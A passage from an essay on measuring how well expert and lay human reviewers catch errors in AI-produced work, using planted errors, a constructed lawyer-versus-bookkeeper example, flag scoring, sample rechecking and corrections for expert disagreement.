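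Experts who noticed a bad AI score seldom changed their own. They revised 21% of their ratings where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was about right. Dong and colleagues take this as a sign that experts often recognise a problem without acting on it. But the experts had already scored the videos themselves, and someone who thinks the AI is wrong has good reason to keep their own score. At work, reviewers approve or reject the output, so a test should record that decision as well as any doubts.

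The planted errors also barely tested the mismatch, because the researchers removed any that required knowledge from outside the video. One such error still appeared in a biology video, which placed the copying of DNA in the first stage of meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, when it happens before meiosis begins. The AI detected the mistake, but all 12 experts accepted the explanation when they first scored the video, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

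### One set of outputs, two kinds of expert

Half of measuring a detection gap is finding out how well experts catch errors, and researchers have already done this for some material. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) collects worked answers in medicine, science, maths, coding and Lojban, mostly with the errors marked. Experts also judged some of the answers without seeing the marks.

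| Material | Judged by | Errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences about law | One expert | 82% | 4% |
| Sentences about Lojban | One expert | 87% | 1% |
| Sentences about surgery | Majority of three clinicians | 90% | 9% |
| Answers to hard medical questions | One clinician | 44% | 8% |

Completing the measurement would require lay reviewers to judge the same sentences in the same amount of time. The last row shows that experts can miss most errors too. The researchers had picked those questions mainly because GPT-4 got them wrong, and many were hard.

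But a gap between experts and lay people could have several causes. The experts might be more careful, better paid or more used to reading long documents. To isolate the mismatch, researchers could use two groups of experts and make each group the outsiders for half of the work:

1. An AI prepares 50 packages for online shops, each with a privacy notice and a sales-tax calculation.
2. Specialists in each field correct all the parts, then plant an error in ten notices and ten calculations chosen at random.
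3. Twenty privacy lawyers and twenty bookkeepers review all 50 packages, with the same time and tools.
4. For each part, they estimate their chance of noticing an error if there is one. Then they approve or reject it, and explain any rejection.

The results might look like this:

| Reviewers and part | Wrong parts rejected (of 200) | Correct parts rejected (of 800) | d′ | Errors they expected to catch |
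|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers, notices | 160 (80%) | 80 (10%) | 2.1 | 85% |
| Lawyers, tax | 50 (25%) | 120 (15%) | 0.4 | 60% |
| Bookkeepers, notices | 40 (20%) | 80 (10%) | 0.4 | 50% |
| Bookkeepers, tax | 150 (75%) | 40 (5%) | 2.3 | 85% |

*Constructed example.*

The detection gap is 60 points for bookkeepers reviewing notices and 50 for lawyers reviewing tax calculations. Carelessness can't explain these gaps, because each group does well in its own field. The notices also aren't harder than the tax calculations, since the two groups together catch half of the errors in each. Reporting only totals would hide the mismatch, because the lawyers catch 53% of all errors and the bookkeepers 48%.

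The rates can also be used to calculate how likely an approved part is to be wrong. If 5% of parts are wrong in ordinary work, a tax calculation has a 1.4% chance of being wrong after a bookkeeper approves it and a 4.4% chance after a lawyer does. For notices, the chance is 1.2% after a lawyer's approval and 4.5% after a bookkeeper's. The error rate before review has to be measured in real work, because the researchers chose the share of wrong parts in the test.

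The last column measures how well reviewers know their limits. The lawyers realise that they are worse at tax, but they still expect to catch 60% of the tax errors and actually catch 25%. Asking reviewers for their estimates again after the review, as the freelancers' experiment did with its confidence ratings, would show whether reading the work makes them more or less realistic. Researchers could also ask reviewers which parts they would send to someone else, as long as the reviewers still give a verdict on those parts.

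If twenty lawyers judge the same ten wrong calculations, their 200 judgments provide less information than 200 separate tests, because one unusually obscure error would lower everyone's score. Ten errors per field is probably too few for a real study. Using more errors and showing each reviewer only some of them would give a more reliable average.

### Scoring a model's flags

The same data can show whether a model flags the right parts. Pairing each of the 100 parts with each of the two kinds of reviewer gives 200 pairs. If a gap of 30 points or more counts as a mismatch, the model should flag 100 of these pairs: the 50 tax calculations when a lawyer reviews them and the 50 notices when a bookkeeper does. *Recall* is the share of those 100 pairs that the model flags, and *precision* is the share of its flags that are correct.

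Suppose a model should flag 100 cases. It raises 90 flags, of which 80 are right, so its recall is 80% and its precision is 89%. A second model may have learned only that tax is difficult, and it flags every tax calculation, whoever the reviewer is. It raises 100 flags, of which 50 are right, so its recall and precision are both 50%. Changing the reviewer while keeping the output the same is therefore a good test of whether a model has estimated the mismatch or only the difficulty.

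A simple rule that sends tax to bookkeepers and notices to lawyers would score 100% here. Researchers need finer categories to find out whether a model can do better. A lawyer may be able to check a tax rate on an official website but not whether a product is exempt. If so, the model should flag only the exemption for the bookkeeper, while the rule would send both.

Developers already score AI systems that look for errors this way. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a checker for research papers. People confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes it reported in 60 papers, a precision of 83%, and it found 60% of 90 planted mistakes. If it finds about the same share of natural mistakes, those 60 papers contain around 440. But a flag for a mismatch can be right even if the flagged part is correct, so counting how many flagged parts contain errors would not measure the accuracy of the flags.

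Flags with good recall and precision don't guarantee fewer mistakes in the finished work, because reviewers may ignore them or check unflagged parts less carefully. To measure the effect directly, researchers could show the flags to a random half of the reviewers and count the planted errors left in each group's finished work.

### Rechecking approved work

Planted errors can't show how often an AI makes mistakes in real work or how many of those mistakes reviewers approve. To estimate this, a firm could draw a random sample of approved parts and have a suitable expert recheck them without knowing who approved them.

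Detecting rare errors requires large samples. If a share *r* of approved parts is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in a sample of *n* is (1 − *r*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%, a firm needs to find no errors in a sample of 59 parts. The required sample rises to 299 for an error rate below 1%, and to 2,995 for one below 0.1%. These numbers assume that the expert catches every error. If the expert catches only 80%, the sample for 1% rises to 373.

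Checking 299 tax calculations at €150 each would cost almost €45,000. The office manager's employer won't pay that, but a company that sells the AI agent could, or a group of small firms could share the cost. Comparing two groups of reviewers costs even more. An 80% chance of telling a 4.4% error rate from a 1.4% one requires rechecking about 490 approved parts from each group. About 20 planted errors per group would usually be enough to tell a 25% detection rate from a 75% one, if each error went to a different reviewer.

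When errors are rare, the expert's false alarms can easily outnumber the real errors. Suppose a bookkeeper with the rates in the example rechecks 500 calculations that lawyers approved, and marks 40 (8%) as wrong. The bookkeeper rejects 5% of correct calculations, so many of the 40 are probably fine. The standard correction, due to Rogan and Gladen, is

true rate = (share marked wrong − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate).

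This gives (8% − 5%) / (75% − 5%), or about 4.3%. Together with the lawyers' own rates, it implies that about 5% of the calculations were wrong before the lawyers saw them. The correction requires good estimates of the expert's rates, so the firm should mix some planted errors into the sample. If a second bookkeeper checked the 40 marked calculations, that would also remove many of the false alarms.

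Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, applied the same correction to an AI judge. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms that human and AI reviewers had made of 82 papers in Nature and its sister journals. The researchers used a language model to identify which criticisms made the same point. In a test set, it correctly classified 87.1% of matching pairs and 96.8% of non-matching pairs, and the researchers used these rates to correct its counts.

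AI could also make rechecking cheaper by doing a first pass. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. Combining systems may help less on other work, because different systems often raise the same points. In the scientists' study, 21% of pairs of criticisms from two different AI reviewers made the same point, compared with 3% from two human reviewers. Litvak did not measure false alarms. A firm would still need an expert to confirm the errors an AI reports and to recheck a random sample of the parts where it finds none.

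### Estimating α from planted errors

Planted errors could also supply α, the number in the delegation model that sets how quickly checking effort turns into detected errors. To fit the model to one clinician's X-ray readings, Huang and colleagues assumed that someone who puts in effort *s* finds an error with probability φ = 1 − e^(−α*s*). Rearranging gives

α = −ln(1 − φ) / s.

The researchers didn't know which AI errors the clinician had noticed, so they inferred φ = 0.093 from how often the clinician and the AI were right, separately and together. They estimated effort from the time spent checking, as a share of the longest checking time, and got *s* = 0.903 and α = 0.108. They dropped the 4.9% of cases in which the clinician seemed to have overruled a correct AI, because their model doesn't allow for false alarms.

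With planted errors, φ is close to the detection rate but inflated by rejections for the wrong reason. The lawyers in the example reject 25% of wrong tax calculations and 15% of correct ones. If unfounded objections are equally common for wrong and correct calculations, the lawyers find (25% − 15%) / (100% − 15%), or about 12%, of the errors. For notices, the same correction gives 78%. Researchers could check these corrected rates against the reasons reviewers give. If the lawyers' effort is 0.6 on both tasks, their α is about 0.2 for tax and 2.5 for notices.

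A better experiment would vary the effort, for example by randomly assigning reviewers 15 or 30 minutes. If lawyers find 12% of tax errors in 15 minutes, the formula predicts 22% in 30. If they still find only 12%, the formula is wrong for them, because it assumes that more effort always finds more errors. That result would be strong evidence that the lawyers lack knowledge rather than time.

### When experts disagree

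All of these measurements require someone to decide which parts are wrong, and experts often disagree. For the law, surgery and Lojban answers in *FindTheFlaws*, two or three experts judged each sentence. Only one expert saw a problem in 16% to 23% of sentences, depending on the subject. Recchia and colleagues left these sentences out when they scored experts and models. That was sensible, but it probably made the detection rates higher than they would be on ordinary text.

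The medical questions were harder still. Two clinicians answered each of 319 questions, with web access and about half an hour per question. On 97 of them, neither chose the official answer. Either the clinicians or the official answer may have been wrong. Most of the clinicians had trained in the UK, while the questions came from US exams, so some of the disagreement may reflect differences in medical practice. A researcher can learn little about a lay reviewer's competence from a disputed answer like these, because nobody can say with confidence whether approving it is a mistake.

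Overall agreement can hide this problem. In the study of 45 scientists, two experts independently rated 908 of the criticisms and agreed 85.8% of the time on whether a criticism was correct. But most of the criticisms were correct, so two people giving verdicts at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, was only 0.28, where 1 is perfect. Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, which is less affected by lopsided data and was 0.82.

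For rare errors, the low kappa seems more informative than overall agreement. If both experts called about the same share of criticisms incorrect, these figures imply that when one did so, the other agreed only about a third of the time. A firm that rechecks approved work should therefore report how often two experts agree that a part is wrong, not how often they agree overall. The scientists agreed even less about importance, giving the same rating on a three-level scale 59.9% of the time. This would affect any attempt to weight errors by importance.

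Experts' judgments also depend on what they know about the work. Partway through the medical labelling, the researchers told the clinicians that the AI had done badly on these questions. The clinician who had answered all of them then agreed with the AI 57.6% of the time, down from 69.1%, and matched the official answers more often. The other clinicians hardly changed. The questions before and after the warning were different, so the warning may not have caused the change, but the result is still a good reason to tell experts as little as possible about where the work came from.

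### Making the test resemble real work

Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a test with errors at several levels of severity. The strongest AI reviewers caught 57% to 73% of the subtlest errors, while the weakest missed most errors even when they were blatant. Severity also affects the detection gap. Anyone would notice a tax rate of 500%, and perhaps nobody would notice a rate that went out of date yesterday, so a lawyer and a bookkeeper would do about equally well on either error. A test should include several levels of severity and report the gap for each.

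The planted errors should also include omissions. In Litvak's test, all seven errors that every system missed were deletions of information from a paper. The missing legal right in the office manager's privacy notice is also an omission. Omissions are easy to forget when planting errors, because changing a number is simpler than working out what a document needs to contain.

Reviewers may also behave differently if they suspect a test. In the BMJ trial, some reviewers searched for the papers online and found the originals. Some assumed that a published paper must be good, while others realised that someone had tampered with it and looked harder. The earlier trial is somewhat reassuring, because one of its five groups did not know about the study and the researchers found no significant differences between groups. However, the published averages combine this group with one that did know, so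 they could hide a modest effect.

An employer could reduce suspicion by planting errors rarely and in ordinary work, after telling staff that it sometimes does this. Someone would have to keep a list of the planted errors and remove them before the work goes out, or one could end up in a customer's tax bill.

Test material also goes out of date. The answers in *FindTheFlaws* came mostly from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and by early 2025 the best models were as good as the researchers' human experts at finding the errors in most of the datasets, with Lojban the clear exception. The material is still useful for testing people, because their abilities haven't changed as quickly. But newer models probably make fewer obvious mistakes, so a reviewer's detection rate on old errors may overstate the share they catch in current work.

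A firm could help keep its tests current by reusing the errors that experts find when they recheck approved work. These are real errors made by the current model, and each has already got past one reviewer. The firm could plant them in similar work and see who else misses them. A test made only of these errors would be unusually hard, so the firm should also include errors that reviewers caught the first time.
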